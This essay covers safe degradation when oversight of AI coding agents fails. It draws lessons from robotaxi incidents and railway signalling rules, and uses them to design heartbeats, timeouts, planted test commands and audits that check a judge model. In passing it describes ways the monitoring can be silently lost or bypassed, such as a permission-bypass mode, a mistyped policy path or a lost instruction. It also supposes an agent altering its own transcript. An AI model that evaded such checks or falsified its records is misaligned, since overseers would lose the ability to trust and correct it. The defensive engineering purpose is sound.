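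Events the following summer partly supported the critics. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after the holiday fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed a tow. The city's mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

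Waymo's change is sensible for dark signals, where the cars have a definite rule and long practice in applying it. It does not justify dropping human confirmation where no such rule exists.

### The Cruise crash

A car can also do harm by moving to a better stopping place. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator, found that the car dragged her about 20 feet.

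According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software responded to a collision by either keeping the car still or pulling it out of traffic, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. In this case, it classified a frontal collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving. It recalled the software on all 950 driverless systems and replaced it with a version that would have kept the car still.

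NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, warned in its recall notice that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury. It later closed its investigation, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had ceased operations.

The remote staff were working normally that night. According to Koopman's timeline, they were connected to the car by video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. If the car had stayed still for those few seconds, they would probably have kept it there, since the video showed a person landing on the hood. Another safeguard limited the harm. The car detected a slipping wheel, entered a degraded mode and slowed to a halt. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

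Koopman suggests that public anger about robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. If so, trying to reduce one harm from stopping contributed to a worse harm. Waymo came under similar pressure after the blackout.

The two cases support different rules about waiting for a person. The Cruise car had hit something it could not identify, so there were strong reasons for it to stay still, and help was seconds away. A Waymo at a dark signal had a rule to follow and might have to wait many minutes for help. A designer therefore has to compare how much information the system has about its situation with how long an answer will take.

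### A half-finished database migration

The coding agent that was moving customer records when its judge became unreachable faces a similar choice. Suppose it has a million records to move, in batches of 10,000 that take a minute each. It copies each batch into the new table and then deletes those records from the old one. The judge goes down during batch 61. About 600,000 records are now in the new table, but the company's application still reads only the old one, so 60% of customers can't log in.

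| Response | Further unsupervised work | Resulting state | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at once | None | Records split, with batch 61 perhaps half moved | Customers stay locked out, and some records may exist twice |
| Roll back | About an hour | Old table restored, if all goes well | A mistake destroys records that were intact |
| Finish the current step | Up to a minute | Records split between complete batches | Customers stay locked out |
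| Hand over to an engineer | None after the handover | Depends on what the agent did first | Nobody answers, or the engineer misreads the situation |

By the simple argument, the agent should freeze, but here that prolongs an outage for 600,000 people. Rolling back would end the outage, but the agent would have to run about 60 batches of copying and deleting with no judge. Rolling back may also be impossible, because if the new table stores first and last names in a single field, no command can reliably separate them.

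Finishing the current step is a modest compromise only if the step is short. The agent works unsupervised for up to a minute if the step is a batch, but for another 40 minutes if it is the whole migration, which ends with deleting the old table. The operator has to define the step beforehand, because an agent left to interpret the instruction could choose either meaning.

Handing over to the engineer still requires one of the other responses, because the database has to be in some condition until the engineer gets to a computer. Taking over is also demanding. Kröger and Brettin describe a similar job for a stranded car. A remote operator has to understand the situation, find out whether its cause has gone, and decide whether to leave the car, return it to traffic or move it a short way. They expect errors when someone with little to do suddenly faces a task like this, and an engineer woken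 at three in the morning is in much the same position.

The best response here is probably to finish the batch, freeze and call an engineer, who can then decide whether to roll back. In Smith's terms, this is the attainable condition, while the expected condition is a database that every customer can use. The outcome is still bad, and the fault lies in how the company planned the migration.

A better plan would leave the old table intact. The agent only copies records, and the application keeps reading the old table. Engineers set up a rule beforehand that makes the database write every new change to both tables, so the copies stay current even if the agent stops. Each batch runs as a transaction, meaning the database either completes all of it or undoes all of it. Once the copy is complete and checked, an engineer switches the application to the new table using a reversible setting. A week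 later, someone approves deleting the old table.

If the judge now fails during batch 61, the agent can freeze at once, and the company loses only time and some storage space. The engineers have made stopping nearly harmless here, but some work can't be arranged this way. If an agent is emailing a safety warning to 5,000 customers, stopping halfway leaves 2,500 of them uninformed, and the most the company can do in advance is keep a reliable record of who has received it.

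### What a safe stop needs in advance

Before an agent starts work, its operator should know where it can stop. Brettin and colleagues consider a remote operator guiding a car through a construction site that the car's own software can't handle. If the connection drops, neither the remote operator nor the software can bring the car to a safe stop. They propose allowing remote driving only if the vehicle has a dedicated system that can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the connection. Kröger and Brettin similarly suggest that automated cars should perhaps stay off a road they can drive if stopping there would be unacceptable. Likewise, the coding agent should not begin a step it could not safely abandon if the judge became unavailable. If such a step is unavoidable, an engineer should be present for it.

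The stopping procedure must also work without the layer that has failed. If the agent invents a rollback during the outage, it issues new commands that nobody has checked. Instead, an engineer and the judge can approve a rollback script before the migration begins, and an ordinary program can run it. To avoid repeating the Cruise car's error of acting on a mistaken classification of the crash, the script should first confirm the state of the database, for example by counting the records in each table, and change nothing if the counts aren't what they should be.

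There must also be enough people to deal with the stops. The SFMTA asked the state to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to test them with public agencies in tabletop or on-road exercises. Kröger and Brettin warn that the road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from one fleet. A company with 200 agents that share a judge has the same problem, because one outage could leave its engineers with 200 half-finished tasks at once.

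Finally, staff have to practise. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but an employee told Quinn Emanuel that colleagues abandoned it on the night of the crash because it was "too manually intensive". A rehearsal might have revealed this earlier. To rehearse for the migration, engineers could run the agent on a copy of the database, turn off the judge during a randomly chosen batch and count how many customers could still log in.

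## Detecting that an oversight layer has stopped working

Engineers who turn off the judge in a rehearsal know that it is off, but when a layer fails in normal use, a person or an automated check has to detect it. A *degradation path* is the planned sequence of steps from normal operation, through modes with tighter limits, to a stop. Each step needs an event to trigger it, so if nothing detects the loss of a layer, the path never starts and the agent keeps all its permissions.

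### Right-side and wrong-side failures

Railway engineers classify equipment failures by their effect on protection. A *right-side failure* restricts traffic, as when a signal turns red because its circuit has broken. Trains stop, so someone notices and calls a technician. A *wrong-side failure* removes protection while the equipment still appears to work.

The best-known British example is the Clapham Junction accident of 1988. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Summary of learning* (2023) explains that a loose wire left over from a resignalling project touched other circuitry. As a result, a signal that should have been at danger showed proceed, and a train hit the one in front, killing thirty-five people. The driver had no way to tell that the signal was faulty.

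The European Union Agency for Railways' *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) defines a wrong-side failure more broadly, as any equipment failure "tending to cause danger to rail traffic". It calls the failure *protected* if another part of the signalling system still gives acceptable protection, and *unprotected* otherwise.

The same terms apply to the coding agent. If its judge crashes and Claude Code blocks every command that needs a verdict, the failure is right-side. If someone mistypes the path to a policy script and the commands run unchecked, the failure is wrong-side. This wrong-side failure is protected for commands that a deny rule would also block, and unprotected for commands that only the script checks.

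Right-side failures get reported because they stop people from working, whereas a wrong-side failure may even make work go faster. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, thinks some wrong-side failures go unnoticed despite a robust reporting system. Its *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) gives the example of a track circuit, an electrical train detector, that fails to register a train. At many signal boxes, a signaller may discover this only by looking at the right part of a panel at the right moment. Some trains also carry older protection equipment that does not alert the driver when it is inactive.

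### The Cambrian Coast line, October 2017

The Cambrian lines in Wales, which were Britain's pilot for the European Rail Traffic Management System, have no signals beside the track. Instead, a computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to travel along a specified stretch of line. The message includes the maximum speed, which a screen in the cab displays and equipment on the train enforces.

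Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force in October 2017, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. Signallers entered restrictions into a separate management system, which passed them to the radio block centre. Each restart erased the restrictions from the radio block centre's memory, so the management system had to send them again.

RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) sets out what happened.

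| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, just after 23:00 | A train requests a piece of track that the system has already given to another train. The radio block centre restarts as a precaution, and the speed restrictions fail to load. |
| About 23:19 | The signallers' display shows every restriction as loaded, and they allow normal working to resume. |
| 20 October, 07:17 | Passenger services begin. Three trains cross the affected line, and their drivers report nothing. |
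| About 10:02 | A fourth train approaches a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where the limit should be 30 km/h. Its driver then reports a fault with the cab display. |
| About 10:11 | A technician restarts the radio block centre, but the restrictions still do not load. |
| About 11:51 | After more failed attempts, the technician calls the supplier. Staff are now running trains by spoken and written instructions. |
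| 15:50 | Normal working resumes, after staff have re-entered the restrictions by hand and a test train has confirmed that they arrive. |

Nobody was hurt. The restart was a right-side response to a conflict and briefly withheld new permissions from three trains. The line had 10 to 12 such restarts a year. The wrong-side failure happened during the recovery, when everyone had reason to think the problem was over.

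The cause was probably a corrupted entry in the management system's database. The part of the software that stopped had both sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and reported back which ones the centre held. The signallers' terminal received new data only when something changed, so when no data arrived, it kept showing the restrictions from before the restart. The software also enabled the button for resuming service, which should have stayed inactive.

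The procedure required signallers to compare the display with a printed list before pressing the button, and the two matched. The system's designers relied on this comparison because the management system alone did not meet the required level of safety. But the comparison depended on the equipment it was meant to check, and the same fault that lost the restrictions had left the old ones on the screen.

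Automatic checks missed the fault for a similar reason. Every half second, the software exchanged messages to confirm that the management system's links to the terminal and the radio block centre were intact. No alarm sounded because both links were intact and nothing monitored the part of the program that connected them.

The fault produced a few visible clues. After a normal restart, the flags that mark restrictions on the display return one by one, but with this fault they all reappear together. Signallers were not required to watch the flags return. An error message would also have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room, but staff do not normally work there, and RAIB thinks they probably would not have understood it.

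The drivers had a separate weekly notice listing the restrictions. RAIB suggests that staff may trust the speed on the cab display over their memory of the notice. The three drivers who reported nothing do not deserve much blame, since the system was supposed to enforce the limits without relying on anyone's memory.

### Recommendations and repairs

RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail, which owns the line, to adopt a mandatory procedure for assuring the safety of software it buys, and to improve how the industry collects and shares lessons from software failures. It also asked Network Rail and the supplier, Hitachi STS, to preserve the data investigators would need after a future failure. RAIB could not confirm that corruption was the cause of this failure because staff had deleted the database and overwritten logs during the recovery.

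The other two recommendations were for Hitachi STS alone. RAIB asked the company to review its safety processes, with attention to separate data paths, protection against corrupted data and error messages that reach users. RAIB also asked for a technical fix so that the right restrictions would be in place after a restart.

That fix came into use in May 2022, more than four years after the incident, according to Stewart's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2024), a letter from the regulator to RAIB. The radio block centre now stores the restrictions in memory that survives a restart. Engineers had made the same change to a related system on a French high-speed line before that system entered service, so that staff would not have to check the restrictions after every restart.

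In the meantime, staff at the control centre had to rely on procedures. At first, they re-entered every restriction by hand after a restart and sent out a test train. Later, they checked the automatic loading against a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also checked every day that trains were receiving the restrictions.

Simon French, then the chief inspector, drew a general lesson in RAIB's summary: "Digital railways need to detect when they have failed". He is right, but the eventual repair also shows the value of removing the opportunity for failure. When the software shortens the conversation, the coding agent's judge can lose an engineer's instruction not to push code. The company could test for this, but storing the instruction outside the conversation as a deny rule would be simpler. The rule would still miss a push made under another name, so a test would remain useful.

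### A train's response to radio silence

The Cambrian trains kept receiving messages, but a train may also receive none. The European Train Control System, the part of the wider system that supervises trains, handles this with an onboard timer. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* defines the timer's limit, a setting also called T_NVCONTACT, as the longest time without a safe message from the radio block centre before the train reacts.

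ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of its handbook for drivers, lists three possible reactions when the limit passes:

- The train makes an emergency stop, known as a train trip.
- The train applies its service brake, which it also uses for ordinary braking.
- The train does nothing.

A national setting determines which one applies. *Overall ETCS* (2024), a railway engineering guideline from the ERTMS Users Group, explains that such settings let each country fit the system to its own safety rules and older signalling.

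If the service brake comes on, the system releases it when a new consistent message arrives or when the train has stopped. A train that stops without a new permission may not continue until a signaller authorises it, and speed limits may then apply. These reactions do not apply in a *radio hole*, a known area without a reliable connection, because silence there is not evidence of a fault.

A timer on the train still works if the radio network or control centre fails. Similarly, the timer for an agent should run in the software that executes the agent's commands and should not depend on the judge's servers. An alarm that shares those servers may go down with the judge, just as Google's status page went down in June 2025 with the services it reported on.

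### Choosing the time limit

A longer limit lets a train travel further without supervision. At 160 km/h, a train covers about 440 metres in 10 seconds and 2.7 kilometres in a minute, before it begins to brake. The ERTMS Users Group therefore advises engineers to allow for the delay elsewhere in the signalling, for example when a signaller cancels a route that a train has not yet reached.

If the limit is too short for the quality of the radio network, ordinary gaps in reception will set off the brakes and stop the train needlessly. The driver's screen has its own timer for reporting a lost connection, and if the braking limit is shorter, the train may brake before the driver sees any warning.

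An operator of AI agents faces the same trade-off. Suppose the log monitor sends a *heartbeat*, a regular message showing that it is running, every 10 seconds (8,640 times a day), and the network loses 1% of these messages at random. If the agent pauses whenever one is missing, it will pause unnecessarily about 86 times a day. If it pauses only after three in a row are missing, the operator can expect about 8,640 × 0.01³, or 0.009, false alarms a day, roughly one every four months.

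Waiting for three missing heartbeats adds 20 seconds to the detection time. An agent that runs a command every five seconds could run four more commands during the delay. The delay is acceptable if those commands only read files, but not if one of them deletes a database. An operator can use a shorter limit for riskier work, or make the most dangerous commands wait for a verdict so that their safety does not depend on a heartbeat. Networks also tend to lose messages in bursts, so three consecutive losses are more common than this calculation suggests. It is better to measure the actual gaps between heartbeats before choosing a limit.

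Engineers also have to decide which messages reset the timer. On a train, any message does. Suppose the control centre sends an emergency message that is lost to poor reception, and then a routine message gets through. The routine message resets the timer, and the train carries on without the emergency message. The ERTMS Users Group recommends that the control centre send only safety-related messages until the train has acknowledged the emergency message. If the train never receives it, the timer will eventually run out and trigger the train's reaction.

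A log monitor could use the same method. After ordering an agent to stop, it would stop sending heartbeats until the agent acknowledged the order. If the order was lost, the agent would still pause when its timer ran out.

### Four ways to check an oversight layer

Heartbeats show whether a layer is running, and timeouts limit how long the system waits for each answer. Operators can plant dangerous actions to test whether a layer blocks them, and compare the number of actions an agent has taken with the number reviewed. Each method detects some of the five forms of partial failure and misses others.

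| Form of failure | Heartbeat | Timeout | Planted dangerous action | Comparing actions with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it at the next test | Catches it if actions went ahead |
| Late | Usually misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the test measures the delay | Catches it if the records include times |
| Overloaded | Misses it | Misses it until answers become late | May catch it during busy periods | Misses it |
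| Silently wrong | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the test resembles the error | Misses it |
| Switched off | Catches it if the heartbeat stops too | Misses it if nothing requests an answer | Catches it at the next test | Catches it |

**Heartbeats** are fast and use few resources, but they can come from a part of the program that is still running after the important part has stopped, as happened on the Cambrian line. A judge should therefore send a heartbeat only if it has recently returned a verdict, and a log monitor only if it has recently read a new entry. The log monitor could also include the number of the last entry it read, which would show whether it was falling behind.

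Timeouts can detect a failed oversight layer only if the system sends that layer a request. If an engineer starts Claude Code in the mode that bypasses permission checks, nothing sends the judge a request, so no timer starts. Timeouts also don't measure the quality of reviews, so a reviewer who approves every request within three seconds will never trigger one.

**Comparing actions with reviews** would catch both the bypass mode and the policy script with the mistyped path. If a database's own log contains 400 commands from the agent and the script's log contains 388 decisions, at least 12 commands ran without review. The script might also have reviewed one command twice and missed another, so the company should give each command an identifier and match the records individually. The list of actions should come from the database or server that carried them out, because the agent may have altered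 its own transcript, and a logging fault could remove both an action and its review.

According to ORR, modern railway signalling can raise an alert when track circuits operate in an unexpected sequence, so detection depends less on a signaller looking at the panel. A company could likewise raise an alert whenever a command's execution timestamp is earlier than its approval timestamp.

**Planted dangerous actions** are the only method of the four that directly tests whether a layer makes the right decision. For example, a test program could submit a command to delete a decoy database and check that it fails. The command should follow the same route as a real one, because a test sent straight to the judge cannot show whether the software still enforces the judge's verdicts. It must also be harmless if it succeeds, since the layer may be broken.

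One planted command a day is enough to detect a judge that approves everything, but detecting a modest rise in the miss rate takes many more. Suppose the company accepts a miss rate of 5%. A judge with exactly that rate has a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, of blocking 60 independent test commands in a row. If the judge blocks all 60, the company has good evidence that the true rate is below 5%, but only for dangerous commands like the ones in the test. Similarly, Stewart writes that conventional testing could not guarantee the repaired Cambrian system's software, so the case for its safety rested mainly on compliance with development standards.

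Planted requests can also test whether human reviewers are paying attention, especially late in a shift or when the queue is long. But the tests add to the workload, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. An overloaded reviewer is probably easier to detect by measuring requests per hour and the time spent on each, although neither figure proves that the decisions are bad.

### How often to test

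A hidden fault lasts until a test or an accident reveals it. Reliability engineers use a simple formula to estimate how much of the time a layer will be broken without anyone knowing. Let λ be the rate at which hidden faults occur and T the time between tests. If λT is small, the probability of a fault in any one interval is about λT. The fault is equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for T/2. The average unavailability U, the share of time for which the layer is not working, is therefore

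U ≈ λT × (T/2) ÷ T = λT/2.

Suppose a judge develops one hidden fault a year, and each week the company's agents issue one dangerous command that only the judge would stop.

| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Hidden downtime per year | Dangerous commands let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1/365 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.14% | About 12 hours | About one in 14 years |
| One month | 1/12 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.2% | About 15 days | About two a year |

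The formula assumes that faults occur at a steady rate, that every test finds any fault present, and that repair is immediate. If the daily test instead detects only 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden until an annual audit, the unavailability rises to about 0.9 × 0.14% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.1%. This is worse than the unavailability with a monthly test that finds every fault. A company that already tests daily would therefore gain more by making its tests more varied than by running them every hour.

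The fault rate is also hard to estimate. Operators can count only the hidden faults they eventually find, so the under-reporting that concerns ORR would make λ look too low. Some faults stay hidden for months. RAIB describes a 2021 derailment at Dalwhinnie, Scotland, caused by a wiring error inside a machine that moves the rails at a junction. Staff had installed the machine nine months earlier and missed the error because the final testing was interrupted.

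Faults caused by changes do not occur at a steady rate, so tests should run after relevant events as well as on a timetable. On the Cambrian line, a test between the restart and the first train could have protected all four trains, whereas a daily test at noon would have come two hours after the driver's report. For an AI agent, the relevant events include restarts, new versions of the judge's model, edits to the policy scripts and each shortening of a conversation. After the software shortens the engineer's conversation, it could ask the judge to assess a push to a decoy server. If the judge approves the push, the instruction not to push has probably been lost.

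Backups need to be tested separately from the systems they back up. RAIB found that the Cambrian restrictions had loaded correctly after the previous restart, on 27 September, so any corruption must have occurred in the next 22 days. Throughout that period, the radio block centre still held the right restrictions and sent them to trains. A daily check of what the trains received would have passed every time, because the fault affected only the ability to reload the data. A company with a standby judge could miss a fault in the same way if it sent all its planted commands to the main judge. To test the standby, the company has to switch over to it on purpose and plant a dangerous command there too.

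## Railway rules for running with protection missing

Once a test or a timer has shown that an oversight layer is gone, the operator needs a rule for what the agent may still do. Railways have written such rules in unusual detail. In the United States, a freight train that loses its automatic protection en route may run at up to 49 mph on one line and 40 mph on another, with a lower limit on either if it carries poisonous gas.

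### Blocks, signals and automatic protection

A fast train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see ahead, so railways divide the line into *blocks* rather than rely on drivers to spot the train in front. Sydney Trains' *Glossary* (2025) defines a block as a portion of track that allows only one train movement at a time. A signal at the entrance shows whether the driver may go in.

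If a driver misses a red signal, *automatic train protection* applies the brakes. Britain fitted a simpler system at its riskier signals, and ORR reports an estimate that this removed about 85% of the main-line risk from trains passing red signals. The American system, positive train control (PTC), covers nearly 59,000 route miles. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024), a proposal to amend the rules, the law requires PTC to be designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from speeding, entry into work zones and movements through wrongly set switches.

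Signalling equipment usually stops the trains when it fails. This is safe in the short term, but the stoppage can be long. The trade magazine Rail Engineer describes a failure between Cheadle Hulme and Crewe, in north-west England, that closed the line for three days. Much of the stopped traffic could have moved safely. Rail Technical Strategy's *Degraded Mode Working System (DMWS)* (2020) points out that some of the closed routes are clear, but staff lack the information to confirm it. Railways therefore have procedures, known in Britain as *degraded working*, for moving trains while the equipment is broken.

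### The American speed limits

The Code of Federal Regulations' *PTC system use and failures*, section 236.1029 of Title 49, covers a train whose PTC fails en route, meaning after it has left its first terminal. These were the limits in July 2026:

| Protection that remains | Train | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cab signals with automatic train control | Any | 79 mph |
| Block signals only | Passenger | 59 mph |
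| Block signals only | Freight | 49 mph |
| Block signals only | Freight with toxic-inhalation cargo | 40 mph |
| Neither | Any without toxic-inhalation cargo | 40 mph |
| Neither | Any with toxic-inhalation cargo | 30 mph |

Cab signals repeat the signal inside the locomotive, and automatic train control can apply the brakes if the crew doesn't respond. Toxic-inhalation cargo is any substance, such as chlorine, that poisons people who breathe it. Cars that hold only a residue of it don't count.

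Besides limiting speed, the rule requires the crew to report the failure to a designated railroad officer as soon as it is safe and practicable. If the fault is in the train's own equipment, the train may go no farther than the next designated place for repairing or exchanging it.

On some lines, PTC is also the only means of delivering mandatory directives, the orders that tell a crew where it may go. A crew that loses PTC there loses these orders as well as its protection. The railroad must then establish an *absolute block* ahead of the train, a stretch of track that no other train may occupy. Until it does, the train may not exceed *restricted speed*, which is at most 20 mph and often much less.

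The regulation dates from 2010, and the government has amended it several times. The two amendments of July 2025 were minor. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) removed some paperwork, and the US Department of Transportation's *Administrative Updates to the Rules, Standards, and Instructions* (2025) made changes such as correcting addresses. A railroad can ask to follow a different procedure, which the regulator may approve only if it is at least as safe.

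### Failures before departure

The table doesn't apply to a train whose PTC fails to start up before departure. Such a train generally may not run. A temporary exception let these trains run under similar limits while railroads got used to the technology, but it expired at the end of 2022.

It makes sense to treat the two cases differently because a train that hasn't left can wait where it is, while a train that stops halfway can strand its passengers and block the line. In Europe, ERA's handbook makes the same distinction for the voice radio. A train with a broken radio may not start a service on a line that requires one. If the radio breaks during the journey, the train may continue as long as the driver and signaller have another way to talk. Otherwise, it may go to the nearest place for a repair. The same distinction would let the coding agent finish batch 61 of its migration while the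 judge is down, but not start a new migration.

The American rule works less well when one fault affects many trains. In 2023, faults outside the train, such as in a railroad's central servers, kept PTC from starting on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains. The Federal Railroad Administration knew of eight system-wide outages that year. It proposed letting trains run for 24 hours under the en-route limits after such an outage, and then only at restricted speed. It intended the slower second stage partly to make railroads repair the fault sooner.

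The text in force in July 2026 doesn't include this proposal, so railroads have had to ask for permission each time. On 5 December 2025, a server outage disabled PTC on two Florida railroads, Brightline and the Florida East Coast Railway. According to a notice from the US Department of Transportation, both asked to keep running and received conditional permission the same day. Same-day approval is quick for a regulator, but it still leaves trains waiting for a decision that someone could have made months earlier.

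### Collisions at restricted speed

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) defines restricted speed as a speed that lets the train stop within half the distance the operator can see, and never more than 20 mph. The stopping requirement matters more than the 20 mph cap. If the crew can see 20 car lengths of clear track, the train must be able to stop in ten. The half-distance requirement also lets two trains approaching each other both stop in time.

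A little algebra shows how far below 20 mph the limit can fall. A train that brakes at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. If the crew can see a distance *R*, this must be no more than *R*/2, so

v ≤ √(aR).

Suppose a heavy train slows by 0.3 metres per second every second. With 400 metres of clear view, the formula allows about 24 mph, so the 20 mph cap applies. With 100 metres, around a curve or in fog, it allows about 12 mph, before accounting for the crew's reaction time.

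In many systems, PTC's restricted mode enforces the upper speed limit but not the stopping distance. It can't detect a standing train or a wrongly set switch. The Federal Railroad Administration is concerned that some crews now treat the enforced limit as the whole rule. Its advisory lists seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 that appear to involve breaches of restricted speed or related signals. In five of them, the train was moving at 20 mph or less when it hit something. One of those five, at 17 mph, injured passengers and crew. Another, at 13 mph, pushed derailed cars onto the next track, where a third train hit them.

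These figures are speeds at impact, so some trains may have been going faster before braking. The findings are preliminary, and the agency mentions distraction and poor train handling as well as reliance on PTC. Still, they are good evidence that staying under a numerical cap isn't enough. An engineer who knows that the judge is down and that software blocks the worst commands might similarly assume that any command the software allows is fine.

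### European train modes

The European Train Control System (ETCS) divides protection into operating modes. In each successive mode below, the train's equipment supervises less and the driver has to do more.

| Mode | What the equipment supervises | What the driver must do | German ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | Speed and distance along the whole permitted route | Drive within the limits on the screen | Set by the line and the train |
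| On sight | A speed ceiling and the end of the permitted route | Look out for trains or obstacles, because the track may be occupied | 40 km/h |
| Staff responsible | A speed ceiling and, if the railway sets one, a distance | Check the route and follow the signaller's instructions | 40 km/h, or 20 km/h on some lines |
| Isolation | Nothing | Drive under the railway's own rules | None that ETCS can enforce |

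The ceilings come from a list that DB Netz (2022), which then operated most of Germany's rail network, sent to makers and users of the equipment. The lower staff-responsible ceiling applies to lines where ETCS supervises only in the background while the driver follows trackside signals.

The speed ceiling does not always fall when the equipment supervises less. The on sight and staff responsible modes have the same limit on most of the German lines, although the equipment has much less information about the route in staff responsible. A train on track with no ETCS equipment may go faster, at 50 km/h. This is most likely because the ceilings depend on the hazard as well as on the remaining protection. A train running on sight may meet another train, so the driver has to be able to stop for it.

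The German list also sets no maximum distance for staff-responsible running, though the system can enforce one. Elsewhere, a train that exceeds the limit makes an emergency stop, and the ERA handbook lists "SR distance exceeded" among the messages a driver might then see. A country with the same equipment can choose a much tighter rule.

Staff isolate the onboard equipment when it is too faulty to leave connected. A speed limit would be most useful then, but equipment that is cut off from the brakes can't enforce one. The American limits have the same weakness. If the PTC unit in a locomotive has failed, it can't hold the train to 49 mph, and the limit depends mostly on the crew.

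### British degraded working

In Britain, a driver held at a signal stuck at red because of a fault needs the signaller's authority to pass it. They confirm by phone or radio which train and which signal they mean. The signaller must make sure the train can go forward safely, including over any junctions and level crossings. The driver then proceeds slowly enough to stop short of anything on the track.

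Repeating this at every failed signal takes time. RSSB, which publishes the British Rule Book, has gradually allowed one authority to cover more signals. An earlier issue of its instructions let the signaller authorise a driver to pass two successive signals held at red by the same fault, which RSSB said was to save time. For a longer stretch, the signaller can treat everything between an entrance signal and an exit signal as one long block for one train. RSSB's *Passing a signal at danger or an end of authority (EoA)* (2025), in force since 6 December 2025, calls this *extended block working*. This method replaced two older ones, one for planned work and one for unexpected failures.

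A single method replaced the separate emergency and planned methods for several reasons. RSSB's *Keeping trains moving with efficiency during signal failures and planned work* acknowledges that adverse incidents had happened under the older emergency method. The planned method required people to stand by the line with hand signals and detonators, small charges that explode under a passing wheel to warn the driver. With a single method, staff have less to learn, and they use the same routine in planned work that they will need in an emergency. RSSB's *Extended Block Working Ticket* (2025), the redesigned form that the driver and signaller fill in, also makes the exit signal easier to identify.

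Some signals offer a quicker option, a *proceed-on-sight authority*. The signal stays red, but two flashing white lights allow the driver to proceed slowly enough to stop short of any obstruction, without speaking to the signaller first. RSSB's *Control Facilities for use during Lineside Signalling Failures* (2006) introduced it to keep trains moving "safely and without undue delay". In the RailUK Forums thread *main aspect with position light signal*, one person felt that a driver should still stop and check with the signaller, and another replied that the lights are an authority in themselves. Wanting to check is understandable, but a call at every such signal would undo much of the benefit and, during a large failure, add to the queue of drivers waiting to speak to the signaller.

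ORR calls degraded working procedures vulnerable by nature, because they have few engineering controls and depend on people following a process and communicating well. It wants railways to avoid degraded working as far as possible, for example by monitoring equipment remotely and repairing it before it fails.

Drivers don't always follow the process. After the British protection system has stopped a train at a red signal, a driver can reset the equipment and carry on without calling the signaller, which ORR calls "reset and go". Newer equipment reduces this risk. The signaller may also be overloaded, since a fault that stops twenty trains leaves twenty drivers needing the same signaller. Britain is moving control of much of its network into twelve large centres, and ORR knows of cases in which combining workstations there gave one signaller an unmanageable workload.

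### The Degraded Mode Working System

Network Rail has planned a system that would add some of the missing engineering controls. Rail Engineer described in 2020 how it was supposed to work:

1. A train stops at a red signal after a failure, and the signaller selects the affected zone.
2. Separate trackside equipment reads the position of the points, the movable rails at junctions. It then disconnects them from the failed signalling, so that they can't move.
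3. If the points are set correctly, the signaller sends an authority to the screen of the driver's radio, naming the signals where it begins and ends.
4. The driver and signaller confirm it by voice.
5. The train proceeds while satellite positioning counts down the distance left. The first train is limited to 15 mph over points and crossings, and later trains to 50 mph.
6. If the train runs past the end of its authority, an alarm alerts both people.

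The plan was to cut the time needed to set up degraded working from about three hours to 15 or 20 minutes. Network Rail expected to use the system about 200 times a year. If each use saved the full amount, the line would be blocked for over 500 fewer hours a year.

The designers deliberately limited what the system can do, and the driver and signaller still make every decision. The system can't move the points, because that would have required a higher safety rating and made it unaffordable. It doesn't check level crossings either, so the signaller has to enter their status. It does automatically switch off one safeguard, the transmitters that would otherwise brake the train at each failed signal inside the zone.

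Its slow progress is a warning that a fallback used only during failures has to compete for money with improvements that would be used every day. Work on the idea began in 2011, and Network Rail planned a trial in south-west England for late 2022, with test trains at night. RSSB's *Degraded Mode Working System Sub-group*, an undated page, still lists completing an operational trial as the next task, and in July 2025 ORR still described such technology as in development.

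### Design features worth copying

The most useful feature of these rules is that they were written before the failure. A crew that loses PTC at night doesn't have to estimate the risk of continuing, and a manager whose train is late can't talk them into running at 60 mph. The equivalent for the coding agent is a list of the actions it may take when each layer is missing, which the company approves while every layer is working.

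The American limit depends on whether block signals or cab signals still work, not on how serious the PTC fault is or how good the crew's record is. Staff can establish this quickly. The ERA handbook applies the same principle to simpler equipment. A train with no working headlight may continue in the dark, subject to a speed limit, if it has a portable lamp on the front. A train with a failed horn may also proceed, but the driver must be prepared to stop before each level crossing that requires a horn. In both cases, the restriction applies to the particular danger that the missing equipment covered. In an AI system, losing the judge's check on deletions is a reason to restrict deletions, but perhaps not to stop the agent from running tests.

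Cargo affects the limit separately, because chlorine makes a collision far worse without making it more likely. The software company's nearest equivalent to cargo is the data and access an agent holds. An agent with the password to a production database should face tighter limits than one without it, even when both have lost the same oversight layer and are doing the same work.

The rules also name who may authorise a movement. A British driver can't pass a red signal just because the line looks clear, and two people have to agree on which signal they mean. An AI operator could require each approval to name the exact command and expire after one use. Somebody would have to be on duty to give approval, though, and the same caution about overload applies.

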